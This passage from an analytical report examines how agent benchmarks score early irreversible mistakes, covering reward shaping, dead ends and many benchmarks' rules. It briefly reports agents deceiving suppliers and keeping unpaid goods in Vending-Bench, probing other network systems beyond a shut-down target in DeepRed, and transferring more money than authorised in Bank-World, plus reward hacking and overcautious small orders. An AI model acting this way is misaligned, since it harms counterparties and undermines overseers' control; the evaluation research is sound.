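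Scoring a step by what the agent itself would do next can also be too harsh. Suppose an agent buys a refundable ticket for the wrong dates and never cancels tickets. Its prefix value is zero after the purchase, although a more careful agent could get the money back and start again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery* that existing safety methods make agents too cautious because they judge a situation's danger by what the agent's task policy would do there. Their own method judges it by a policy trained only to stay safe.

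The best policy is also difficult to use as a standard, because nobody knows what it is outside small constructed tasks, and an agent may be unable to carry it out. If an agent misread visa rules so often that checking succeeded only 35% of the time, buying at once would give it a better chance. Blaming it for not checking would be a fair criticism of how it reads the rules, but it would be poor advice on what to do next. Shen and colleagues deliberately use the agent's own behaviour as the standard because they want to know when to restart that same agent. A common standard, even an imperfect one, makes more sense for comparing agents.

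Neither standard corrects a bad scoring rule. The values in this section so far are chances of passing under pass-or-fail scoring. If the score is instead the share of checkpoints met, the best policy is to buy at once, so a step grader would penalize the agent 0.075 for checking.

### Progress bonuses

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives a learning agent little guidance, so designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Careless bonuses can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. It received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

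Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how near the goal is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1, or exactly 1 if later rewards count in full. The agent gains by moving closer and pays when it moves away. Without discounting, riding in a full circle earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Any other kind of bonus may change it, unless the designer can rely on some further fact about the task.

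The proof uses the telescoping sum again. Over a run of N steps, the bonuses add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect how policies rank. Discounting shrinks the final potential to zero in a task that never ends, but if the task does end, the final potential remains and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish.

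Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, entering the first brings 110 and entering the second brings 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no real reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a step limit, fixes this. Giving every ending the same potential would also work without discounting, but with discounting, a positive potential at the end would favour agents that finish sooner.

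Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this condition on endings was added later to the 1999 theorem. If the potential comes from a model that has learned to estimate progress, designers have to set it to zero at endings, because training doesn't guarantee that it will be zero there. Bahrpeyma also stresses that the theorem covers only which policy is best, not whether the bonuses will help an agent learn.

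Checkpoint credit breaks the condition. Suppose the potential rises by 0.25 for each of the flight, the hotel and the confirmation. An agent that completes all three for the wrong dates earns 0.75 along the way. Potential-based scoring would subtract that 0.75 when the run ended, leaving a total of 0, but share-of-checkpoints scoring lets the agent keep it. A successful run scores 1 either way, so the checkpoint score equals the pass-or-fail score plus 0.75 for every run that ends with a useless ticket. Buying at once earns this extra 0.75 in 60% of runs and checking first earns it in 10%, which is enough to give buying at once the higher score.

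Some partial credit is still justified. Potential-based bonuses change every policy's average by the same constant, so they cannot change a ranking. An evaluator who wants useful unfinished work to affect the ranking, as in Anthropic's refund example, has to leave some credit on failed runs. By the theorem, doing so redefines success. The credit should match what the unfinished work is worth to the user.

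Potential-based bonuses may also be a poor guide to which step was at fault. In the booking run, the 0.75 deduction falls on the last step, no matter which step ruined the trip. This problem goes away if the potential is the best policy's chance of success, which Klassen gives as the ideal choice. On the failed buy-first run, the agent would then lose 0.30 when it bought the ticket and 0.40 when the dates proved wrong. However, a designer who already knew these chances of success would hardly need the bonuses.

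### Dead ends

Some early mistakes make failure certain. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a situation in which the agent will reach a bad ending whatever it does, though it may go on acting for some time first. If the traveller can't afford a second flight, buying the wrong non-refundable ticket leads to a dead end. The agent can still book the hotel and send the confirmation, but neither step lowers its prefix value, which is already zero. A grader that looked at these two steps separately might mark both as correct.

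Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, turn this into a limit on risky actions. They give −1 to a bad ending and 0 to everything else, and work out the best score the agent can still expect after taking action a in situation s. This number, Q_D(s, a), lies between −1 and 0. With its sign reversed, it is the smallest probability of a bad ending that the agent can still achieve, and it equals 1 for every action in a dead end. If π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses the action, their limit is

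π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or straight to a bad ending, the agent should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

If the bad ending is a useless ticket, buying at once risks one 60% of the time, so the limit allows an agent to buy at once in at most 40% of runs. The half-and-half agent exceeds this. An agent that buys at once in 40% of its runs stays within the limit, although checking would succeed more often and waste fewer fares. An agent that always declines also stays within the limit. The limit curbs recklessness, but an evaluator needs another measure to detect excess caution.

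The 2021 paper applies the method to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, on whom researchers can't experiment. One neural network estimated the risk of death, and a second estimated the chance of recovery as a check on the first. By these estimates, 12% of the treatments that terminally ill patients received reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The figure depends on how well the records describe each patient's condition, since doctors may have chosen a treatment for reasons missing from the records.

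A dead end is stricter than a point of no return, which is the step after which this agent's measured chance of success stays close to zero. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" and then waited for 81 turns was probably past its point of no return, but it was not in a dead end because it could still have sent its question to the right colleague. Fatemi and colleagues call the opposite of a dead end a "rescue state", a situation from which an agent that chooses correctly at every step is certain to succeed. An agent in a rescue state can still have almost no chance of success if it never makes the right choices.

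### Grading moves in games

Players of chess and backgammon have long used step-level credit to study their own games. A chess program evaluates the position after the player's move and after the best move it can find, and reports the difference as the player's error. Backgammon programs do the same with equity, the number of points a player can expect to win, but must also account for dice rolls.

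According to GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, the program adds up the equity a player gave away and divides it by the number of moves with more than one legal option. An average loss below 0.002 per move earns the rating "Supernatural", and one above 0.035 earns "Awful!". The program measures luck separately, by comparing the equity after each roll with the average over all possible rolls. According to GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis*, a roll that beats the average by more than 0.6 counts as very lucky. Pan and Schölkopf's equation makes the same division between the agent's actions and nature's moves.

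Leaving out forced moves matters for agents too, because an agent graded on its average loss over all steps could improve its grade by adding harmless lookups. A loss of 0.30 from one purchase would average 0.10 per step over a run of 3 steps and 0.01 over a run of 30.

How large a loss must be to count as a serious error also depends on the situation. *Normalizing Errors*, a backgammon article, gives the thresholds one player uses in the opening and middle game. The player counts a loss above 0.080 as a blunder and doesn't count a loss below 0.020 as an error. When the current game will decide the match, the player lowers these thresholds to 0.050 and 0.010. A fixed cut-off for mistakes would be just as hard to carry over from one agent task to another.

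These grades depend on the accuracy of the program's evaluations. GNU Backgammon's manual warns that its error totals are biased towards the program doing the analysis. If its weakest setting, which doesn't look ahead, analyses a game between itself and a stronger setting, the weaker player will look like the favourite, because the weak setting counts moves as errors when they are too good for it to evaluate correctly. The manual recommends the luck-adjusted result, which starts from the actual score, as an unbiased measure. A language model that grades an agent's steps could have the same bias in favour of agents that act as it would.

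Most agent tasks have no evaluator as reliable as a strong game program. A backgammon position is fully visible, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games from it. For other tasks, we can estimate the success rate from a given point by restarting the agent there many times and counting its successes. Detecting a drop in success rate from 0.55 to 0.40, with the drop equal to twice its standard error, takes about 87 restarts from each of the two points. Detecting a drop of 0.02 near 0.5 takes about 5,000 from each.

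The evaluator also has to restore the environment to its earlier state. Giving a model the text of an earlier run doesn't free up a hotel room that someone else has since booked. Zhang's survey proves that, without a restored environment or strong assumptions about the records, a log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent sometimes takes action A and sometimes action B, depending on something the log doesn't record, and succeeds every time. It could be that A would have worked in every run and B only in the runs where the agent chose it, or the reverse. The logs would be identical in both cases.

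Researchers can train a model to estimate prefix values, but they need a good definition of a correct step or a good source of examples. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that agents' actions are not clearly right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back" and lose almost nothing, while one that wants to post a comment seems to move away from its goal when it leaves the page to log in, but it has to log in first. They train a model to predict both the chance of success after an action and the change in that chance since the previous action. Their formula assumes that the environment has no randomness. On the failed buy-first run, a perfect predictor would give 0.40 after the purchase and 0 after the hotel booking that followed the bad news, so the formula would attribute the 0.40 drop to the hotel booking instead of to bad luck.

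Xi and colleagues also describe an older way of producing training examples, which labels an action 1 if any of several continuations succeeds. With eight continuations, buying the non-refundable fare at once would get that label about 98% of the time, and checking first would get it almost always, so the labels would barely distinguish the two choices.

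## The scoring rules that agent benchmarks use

Measuring how much each step changed an agent's chances of success requires many restarts, so most agent benchmarks score the run as a whole. Their rules differ in how they score a run after an early mistake has made full success impossible. Some give the run zero, some let the agent keep earning points, and some deduct the energy or money that the mistake wasted.

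### Pass or fail on the final state

SWE-bench Verified gives a coding agent a reported problem from a popular Python project. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking tests that already passed. Terminal-Bench also tests the agent's finished work, in tasks such as building the Linux kernel from source. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a booking or an order. The grader compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced.

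Under all three rules, an early mistake doesn't affect the score if the agent repairs it in time, but otherwise the run scores zero. A coding agent that makes a bad edit can usually change the file back, so it loses only a few steps. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong order may have no tool for restoring it, and then the run scores zero whatever the agent does next. Under the same rule, an early mistake is therefore much more likely to lead to a zero in customer service than in coding.

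### Credit for checkpoints

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, set 175 tasks in a simulated software company and gave each task a list of checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one task the agent has to copy a code repository, build a program from it and launch a server. The score for a run is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The researchers added the second half to give agents a strong incentive to finish, and it keeps every unfinished run below 0.5. This is the half-and-half rule from the booking example, where a ticket for the wrong dates earns 0.375 and checking first comes out ahead.

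The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro (now outdated), completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged 39.3% on this score. Working backwards from these results shows that its unfinished runs earned about 26% of their available points on average. Partial credit added only 9 percentage points to its score, so the ranking of agents depends mostly on how many tasks they finish.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) includes two to six office tasks in each scenario. The score is the share of checkpoints passed in each task, averaged over the tasks, with no extra credit for finishing. Some tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, a new assignment may come up only during a meeting, so an agent that misses the meeting can lose the points for both the meeting and the assignment.

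*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports four scores for every run. In its benchmark, KNOWS, an agent researches a topic on the web and turns the results into a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Runs are scored on checkpoints, each containing several smaller checks. In the formulas below, C is the number of checkpoints, S_j is the number of checks in checkpoint j, and k_j is the number of those checks the run passes.

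The third column shows scores for an invented slide deck with two checkpoints. The title slide passes both of its checks. The agent has left out one of the content slides, so six of the eight checks in the second checkpoint fail. The last column shows the averages for Comet, an AI browser and the best performer in the study.

| Score | Formula | Invented deck | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
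| Average successful checkpoints | (number of checkpoints with k_j = S_j) / C | 0.50 | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (1/C) × Σ k_j/S_j | 0.625 | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | Σ k_j / Σ S_j | 0.40 | 64.7% |

Gill and colleagues list the scores from strictest to loosest, but either of the last two can be the stricter one. The step fraction gives more weight to checkpoints with many checks. All seven agent set-ups in the study scored lower overall on the step fraction than on the average checkpoint fraction.

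The looser scores can also make a useless result look half finished. One of Comet's slide decks had a layout so bad that nobody could have used it, yet it scored 0.54 on the average checkpoint fraction and 0.59 on the step fraction. Its score of 0.14 for fully completed checkpoints better reflected how poor it was.

A count of failed checks can greatly overstate the number of separate mistakes, because a single omission can cause many checks to fail. For example, a check on a slide's heading can't succeed if the slide doesn't exist. Comet failed 124 checks of how its files were organised, and 84 of those failures came from a single seed task (an original task from which the researchers made variants), where it produced a deck without the requested slide structure.

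### Chains of checkpoints and follow-through marks

This multiplication is strongest when every checkpoint depends on the one before. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten hacking challenges in the DeepRed benchmark. Each challenge has one route to the solution, which the researchers divided into a sequence of checkpoints, such as finding a service, recovering a password and gaining administrator rights. The score is the number of checkpoints the agent completes.

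An agent that can't recover a password it needs to log in also misses every later checkpoint. In a chain of ten checkpoints worth one point each, an agent loses all ten points by failing the first but only one by failing the last.

Suppose an agent passes each of ten stages 90% of the time, provided it has passed the one before. Its chain score, the average share of checkpoints it completes, is 58.6%. If its success rate at the first stage falls to 50%, the chain score drops to 32.6%. If the same fall happens at the last stage, the chain score drops only to 57.1%. The chance of completing the whole challenge falls from 35% to 19% in both cases. A pass-or-fail score therefore drops by the same amount for either weakness, while the chain score drops about 17 times as much for the early one.

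The chain score shows how far an agent usually gets. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps and then tended to get lost, which a pass-or-fail score would have hidden. But the chain score is a weak measure of an agent's skill at the later stages, since many agents never got to attempt them. It can also penalise an agent for taking an unlisted route. The researchers advise writing a separate sequence of checkpoints for each route when a challenge has more than one.

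Points for progress don't account for damage either. In one DeepRed run, the agent kept going after the researchers shut down the target machine, scanned the local network and began probing other systems. The researchers stopped it and fixed the fault, but DeepRed's score has no deduction for such behaviour.

Mathematics examiners give follow-through marks so that pupils don't lose marks repeatedly for one mistake. They grade later work as if the earlier answer had been right. A pupil who works out the side of a square as 6 cm instead of 5 cm, and then gives its area as 36 cm², loses the mark for the side but can keep the mark for the area. Mark schemes often allow examiners to withhold the later marks if the mistake made the rest of the question much easier or led to an impossible answer, such as a probability above 1.

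Follow-through marks would help an evaluator find out which skills an agent lacks. In a hacking challenge, though, there may be no later work to mark because the agent never got in. The evaluator could give the agent the missing password and let it continue, but this would require extra runs.

Follow-through marks can reward recklessness when used as an overall score. In the booking example, the share of checkpoints already gives such marks, since the hotel and the confirmation earn credit as if the dates were valid. But the traveller pays for a useless hotel room as well as the flight, whereas a pupil's wrong answer wastes nobody's money. Fan and colleagues instead give a label of −1 to every later step that depends on an uncorrected error. Follow-through marks are better suited to a separate report on an agent's skills than to the score used to choose an agent.

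### Gates

A gate is a requirement whose failure sets the whole score, or one branch of it, to zero. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks, arranges its requirements in a tree. At the bottom are simple checks that score 0 or 1, and each requirement above them gets its score from the ones directly below. Some requirements are critical and the rest are non-critical. The benchmark's "gate-then-average" rule works like this:

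- If any critical requirement scores below 1, the requirement above it scores 0.
- If all the critical ones score 1, the requirement above scores the average of the non-critical ones.
- If all the critical ones score 1 and there are no non-critical ones, the requirement above scores 1.

In a task to find five pieces of furniture, each piece is non-critical, so an agent that gets only the wardrobe wrong loses a fifth of the credit. Within the wardrobe's branch, however, every detail is critical, so one wrong detail sets the wardrobe's score to zero. The benchmark can also mark requirements as sequential, so that an agent that fails an early requirement gets no credit for the later ones. For example, if an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper also loses the credit for the address.

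This rule would suit the booking example well because it gives credit for useful unfinished work but none for a useless ticket. Neither pass-or-fail scoring nor a share of checkpoints can do both. If valid dates are critical and the other three checkpoints are not, a flight, hotel and confirmation for the wrong dates score 0, while a flight alone for the right dates scores one third.

But once an agent has failed a gate on the whole task, its later actions can't change its score. An agent that notices the wrong dates after the purchase scores 0 whether it stops and tells the traveller or goes on to book a non-refundable hotel. A gate therefore gives agents a reason to be careful before the purchase, but not to limit the damage afterwards.

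Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, object that gates often give no credit for real progress. In their example, an agent had to add a circle to a diagram and update a second diagram. It added the circle, but in the wrong place, and left the second diagram unchanged. The gate rule gives this attempt 0. (They describe the gate as closing when a critical requirement scores 0, but in *Mind2Web 2* any score below 1 closes it.)

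They replaced the gate with the formula

score = max{0, c − 0.3 × (1 − n)},

where c is the average score on critical requirements and n is the average on non-critical ones. Failing every non-critical requirement costs at most 0.3, and failing some of the critical ones no longer costs everything. If all the requirements are of one kind, the score is their plain average.

To test the scoring, human annotators made sample presentations at four levels of completion, from no progress to perfect. The scores matched those levels fairly well (rank correlation 0.77). This is good evidence for slides, where someone can finish a partial edit, but a non-refundable ticket can't be corrected after purchase. If the flight, the hotel and the valid dates are all critical, a run with the wrong dates scores two thirds under this formula, which is enough for buying immediately to score better than checking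 first. If only the dates are critical, the same run scores 0. Whether the rule rewards buying without checking can therefore depend on which requirements the evaluator marks as critical.

### Completion combined with a resource measure

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AstroMemBench*, test whether spacecraft agents can use what they have stored in memory. In one cargo task, the agent has to remember which routes are safe and how much energy they take. It scores 0 if it doesn't deliver the cargo. If it does, its score out of 100 is

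max{0, 100 × min(1, E_min/E) − 25b − 15h},

where E is the energy it used, E_min is the least energy that a safe delivery needs, b is the number of times it ran into a blocked path and h is the number of times it crossed a hazard.

A wrong turn that doubles the energy used therefore halves the score, provided the cargo still arrives. Unlike a final-state grader, this formula penalizes an early mistake even if the agent later recovers from it. It also deducts 15 points for crossing one hazard, about the same penalty as for using 18% more energy than necessary. An agent that remembers only a longer safe route could score higher by crossing the hazard, which would be reckless if a real crossing could destroy the vehicle.

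Another task deducts points for checking. The agent needs a value that it computed earlier, and it can either submit the value from memory or compute it again. A correct answer earns 100 points without recomputing, 90 after one recomputation and 80 after two, while a wrong answer earns 0. If recomputing always gives the right answer, the agent should recompute unless it is more than 90% sure of its memory.

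Some of the benchmark's tasks end with the agent's first valid choice, such as whether to disconnect a supply line or stow it directly, so the agent can't correct a wrong choice. The benchmark instead scores inspection tasks by the share of requirements met.

### Long simulations and games

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a vending machine for a simulated year and scores it by its bank balance at the end. The agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. According to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries fail, and the headline figure is an average over five runs.

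An early loss can cost an agent more than the amount lost, because it leaves less money for stock. Suppose an agent starts with $500 and its balance would grow by 2% a day at first, but it wastes $100 on a bad order the first day. It needs about 11 days to get back to $500, and could stay 11 days behind for the rest of the year. The same mistake in the final week would cost about $100. An agent can also fail to recover. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that, in the original version of the test, every model had some runs that went off course, for example after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

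Even so, this rule favours taking some risks early. Agents start with only $500, while GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. An agent that stays small to protect its $500 gives up much larger potential profits. Staying small seems to have hurt Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. Claude also suspected that its suppliers were part of a test, which may explain some of its caution.

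A final balance doesn't show how the agent made its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, the second-best result, and that it kept goods it hadn't paid for. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described an agent that invented a cheaper offer from another supplier to get a better price. A real business could lose a supplier or be sued for doing either, but the score includes the money as ordinary profit.

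Scoring by money can also favour inaction when most ventures lose money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents start real businesses and compete for profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models started five businesses each and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business. An agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher. In such a short test, money spent on finding customers counts as a loss before it has had much chance to bring in sales.

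TextQuests, a benchmark of classic text-adventure games, scores an agent's progress through each game. In these games, players can often lose an essential object early and discover only much later that they can't finish. If the agent can't restore a saved game after such a mistake, it keeps its progress but may be unable to gain any more. If it can, it only has to repeat some steps, as long as it works out where it went wrong. Allowing restores therefore favours bold exploration, which would be undesirable in an agent that books real flights.

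ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. It scores the agent by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number that humans take. A mistake lowers the score even if the agent recovers, because recovering takes extra actions. Careful exploration does too, so the scoring favours agents that learn the rules from few trials. A sensible precaution that turns out to be unnecessary counts against the agent in the same way as a wasteful move.

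### Anthropic's advice on grading

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic advises grading what an agent produces rather than the steps it took, and giving partial credit. It warns in particular against tests that require certain tool calls in a certain order.

Even a grader that looks only at the result can be too narrow. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the designers had planned, but the benchmark counted the run as a failure. Anthropic also describes tasks, found by the evaluator METR, whose instructions were to reach a stated score but whose grader required agents to exceed it. The grader failed agents that stopped at the target as instructed, but could pass agents that ignored the instruction. Anthropic therefore recommends reading the records of many runs before trusting a score.

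The guide does not address irreversible actions separately. For these actions, grading only the product leaves out the risks an agent took, and partial credit can reward a useless ticket.

Anthropic's sample grader for a customer-service agent checks that the final records are correct, and also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund to 100 or less. These requirements don't force the agent to follow one route. An evaluator could do the same for bookings by grading the final trip and searching the log for purchases the traveller can't use, while leaving the agent free to decide how to find the right ticket.

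### How the rules compare

The last column of this table assumes that the agent, or the developer choosing between agents, wants the highest average score.

| Rule | Effect of an early irreversible error | Choice it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the final state (SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, τ-bench) | Zero if the error blocks success | Checking, if it raises the chance of success; otherwise gambling, since failure costs nothing extra |
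| Half for points, half for completion (Xu and colleagues) | The run keeps less than half of the credit | Finishing the task, or quick partial progress when finishing is unlikely |
| Chain of checkpoints (DeepRed) | The run loses that checkpoint and all later ones | Care at the early stages, with no reason to avoid side effects |
| Share of checks passed (the looser KNOWS scores) | The run loses the failed check and any that depend on it | Acting quickly and carrying on after a mistake |
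| Gate, then average (*Mind2Web 2*) | Zero for the branch or the whole task | Checking critical requirements first, with no reason to limit damage after failing one |
| Average of critical requirements, less a small penalty (PPT-EVAL) | The run loses part of the credit | Checking or rushing, depending on which requirements are critical |
| Completion, adjusted for energy (AstroMemBench cargo task) | Zero if it prevents delivery; otherwise a deduction for wasted energy and hazards | Finishing efficiently, and taking a risk when the safe route costs more than the penalty |
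| Final money (Vending-Bench 2) | The money lost, plus the growth it would have paid for | Early investment when it is likely to pay, even by dishonest means |
| Progress through a game (TextQuests) | Progress may stop; with restores, the agent repeats some steps | Care without restores, bold exploration with them |
| Actions compared with humans (ARC-AGI-3) | No credit for a level the agent can't complete | Learning from few actions, with little spent on precautions |

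## The same runs scored in different ways

The last column of that table comes from arithmetic. Researchers can test part of it by rescoring agents' finished runs under another rule. The actions stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the scoring.

### Partial credit for failed runs

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) added partial credit to stored runs from SkillsBench. SkillsBench is a set of 87 tasks that agents attempt with or without a "skill" (a package of written know-how). Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each task's instructions and official tests to write a checklist of 4 to 15 requirements, without seeing any runs. A program rejected any requirement that didn't quote the instructions word for word.

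GPT-5.4-mini then read the log of each run and marked every requirement yes, no or abstain. It could count only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, so an agent earned nothing by announcing that it had finished. The score is

yes marks / (yes marks + no marks).

A run with three yes marks, one no and four abstentions therefore scores 0.75, the same as a run with six yes marks and two noes.

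The researchers scored 4,455 runs and checked how well the scores separated official passes from failures. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge model reached 0.689 with the checklist and 0.619 when it gave each run one overall mark out of ten. The paired estimate of the gain is 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so the checklist is probably better, but there may be no advantage. Neither method predicts well which runs passed.

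Part of the trouble is that a log may not show the state of the finished work. In one spreadsheet task, the log indicated that all nine requirements had been met, but the saved file failed the official tests. People have the same difficulty. Five annotators rated progress in 96 runs from 12 tasks without seeing the official results. On average, they gave 8.9 out of 10 to runs that had passed and 7.9 to runs that had failed. When they compared two runs of the same task, the checklist matched their preference 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the overall mark.

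A higher score on a failed run could mean that the agent came closer to success, or only that it was busier. The checklist seems to measure more than activity. Four runs in which the agent did nothing of substance all scored 0. When the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for a yes mark with a plausible wrong value, the judge changed its mark to no in 73.5% of cases. The score also fairly described the agent's work in a Terminal-Bench task that required publishing a software package on a local server. The agent got the name, version, import and function right but never built the distributable package or started the server, and it scored 4 out of 6.

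The score doesn't show whether that agent was close to succeeding. Qin and colleagues show that passing runs tend to score higher than failing ones, but they don't test whether a high-scoring failure would pass with more steps or another attempt. In the booking example, a run with the wrong dates meets three of four requirements but can no longer succeed. To find out whether a failed run could still pass, an evaluator would have to let the agent continue.

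The researchers also compared 1,946 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent had a skill. In 879 pairs both runs failed, so a pass-or-fail score shows no effect. With the skill, the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs (about 184) and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7% (about 164). The pass-or-fail score therefore hides large differences between runs. But agents vary between attempts under identical conditions, and that variation alone could produce many rises and falls in nearly equal numbers, so these pairs are weak evidence that skills help or harm.

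### Mean score and full passes

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) scored 1,600 attempts at simulated banking work under two measures. Four models made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks, such as settling a loan or dividing cash between partners. In half of the tasks, the agent gets a single assignment, while in the others a simulated manager answers questions and changes instructions during the task.

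The reward and the full pass are both based on the same verdicts about which requirements an attempt met. The reward gives partial credit for the requirements met, but it is zero if the attempt fails a mandatory one. An attempt gets a full pass only if it meets every requirement. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the requirements that a program could not check, and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the same attempts independently. Both judges were also among the four models tested.

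| Model | Single assignment: mean reward | Single assignment: full passes | With manager: mean reward, Sol judging | With manager: mean reward, Opus judging | With manager: full passes, Sol judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | **0.571** | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | **0.538** | 0.566 | **44.0%** |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 0.422 | 36.5% |
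| GPT-6.1 Sol | **0.638** | **55.0%** | 0.439 | 0.465 | 42.5% |

On the single assignments, Sol leads on both measures, while Gemini is second by mean reward and Opus is second by full passes. On the tasks with a manager, Opus leads on both measures when Sol judges. When Opus judges, Gemini leads in mean reward by 0.005, but Opus still has the most full passes. The margins are too small to rank the models. Opus leads Sol in full passes by 88 attempts to 85, and Rupawalla found no conclusive difference between any of the models on these tasks. The change of leader doesn't look like favouritism by the judge, since Opus's marks raised Gemini's average by 0.061 and its own by only 0.028.

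Gemini does better on mean reward because it has more near misses. It earned partial credit on 59 attempts, while none of the others did so on more than 25. Calculated from the averages, the scores for these attempts were about 0.9 each. In the simulated company of Xu and colleagues, where partial credit has no gates, unfinished runs earned only about a quarter of their points. The gates in Bank-World remove most of the credit for badly flawed work, so the mean reward differs from the pass rate mainly because of runs that were almost right.

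They also give exactly zero to 812 of the 1,600 attempts, for very different reasons. In one task, Gemini could see that its request for approval was still pending, but it transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorised only $43,650. In another, Grok correctly protected a customer's confidential information, but in seven of eight attempts it failed to complete a briefing it was allowed to write. All of these attempts score 0 under both full passes and mean reward, so switching between the two measures cannot separate the unauthorised payment from the missing briefing.

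### Scores for doing nothing

An easy way to audit a benchmark is to test an agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this as part of a checklist for benchmark designers in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. (This is not the Zhu behind the rail task.) On the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o, now long out of date, passed 35%. The *TAU-bench Airline* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists several real models with scores between 10% and 18%.

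The idle agent passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The idle agent also changes nothing, so it passes without reading the policy or answering the customer. These tasks made up 38% of the airline set but only 6% of the retail set.

The forbidden requests keep the test from being one-sided, but combining the two kinds of task into one score causes a problem. An agent could score about 35% by completing 40% of the permitted requests and leaving the database unchanged on 27% of the forbidden ones (an invented split). It would rank below the idle agent, even though it would complete some permitted requests and the idle agent would complete none.

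Later versions corrected many faults but seem to have kept this one. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version with the other 26. The reasons for removal include wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the policy, and dates in the past, but not passing an idle agent. The automated review for faulty tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) could not have caught this fault, because it gives a model only the records of failed runs, and the idle agent's runs pass.

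Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since updated the airline, retail and telecom tasks with fixes from outside contributors. Barres, one of its developers, says this version, τ³-Bench, was released in March 2026. Yet that November, *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders, reported that doing nothing still passes the database comparison on 24 airline tasks of τ²-Bench. On those tasks, the grader scores inactivity the same as a correct refusal.

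Bank-World handles inactivity better. Its mandatory requirements give an idle agent zero on 45 of the 50 tasks. Rupawalla calculated that on the other five, a generous judge could in principle give an idle agent between 0.67 and 0.90, but not full marks.

Pairing the tasks is another remedy. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses 96 retail tasks that the agent should decline, each matched with a version it can complete. The tasks it should decline lack a necessary condition, contain contradictory demands, or hide an obstacle that the agent can find only by looking something up. If an evaluator gives credit only when an agent handles both tasks in a pair correctly, an agent that always declines or always acts scores zero.

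### Two scores for a refusal

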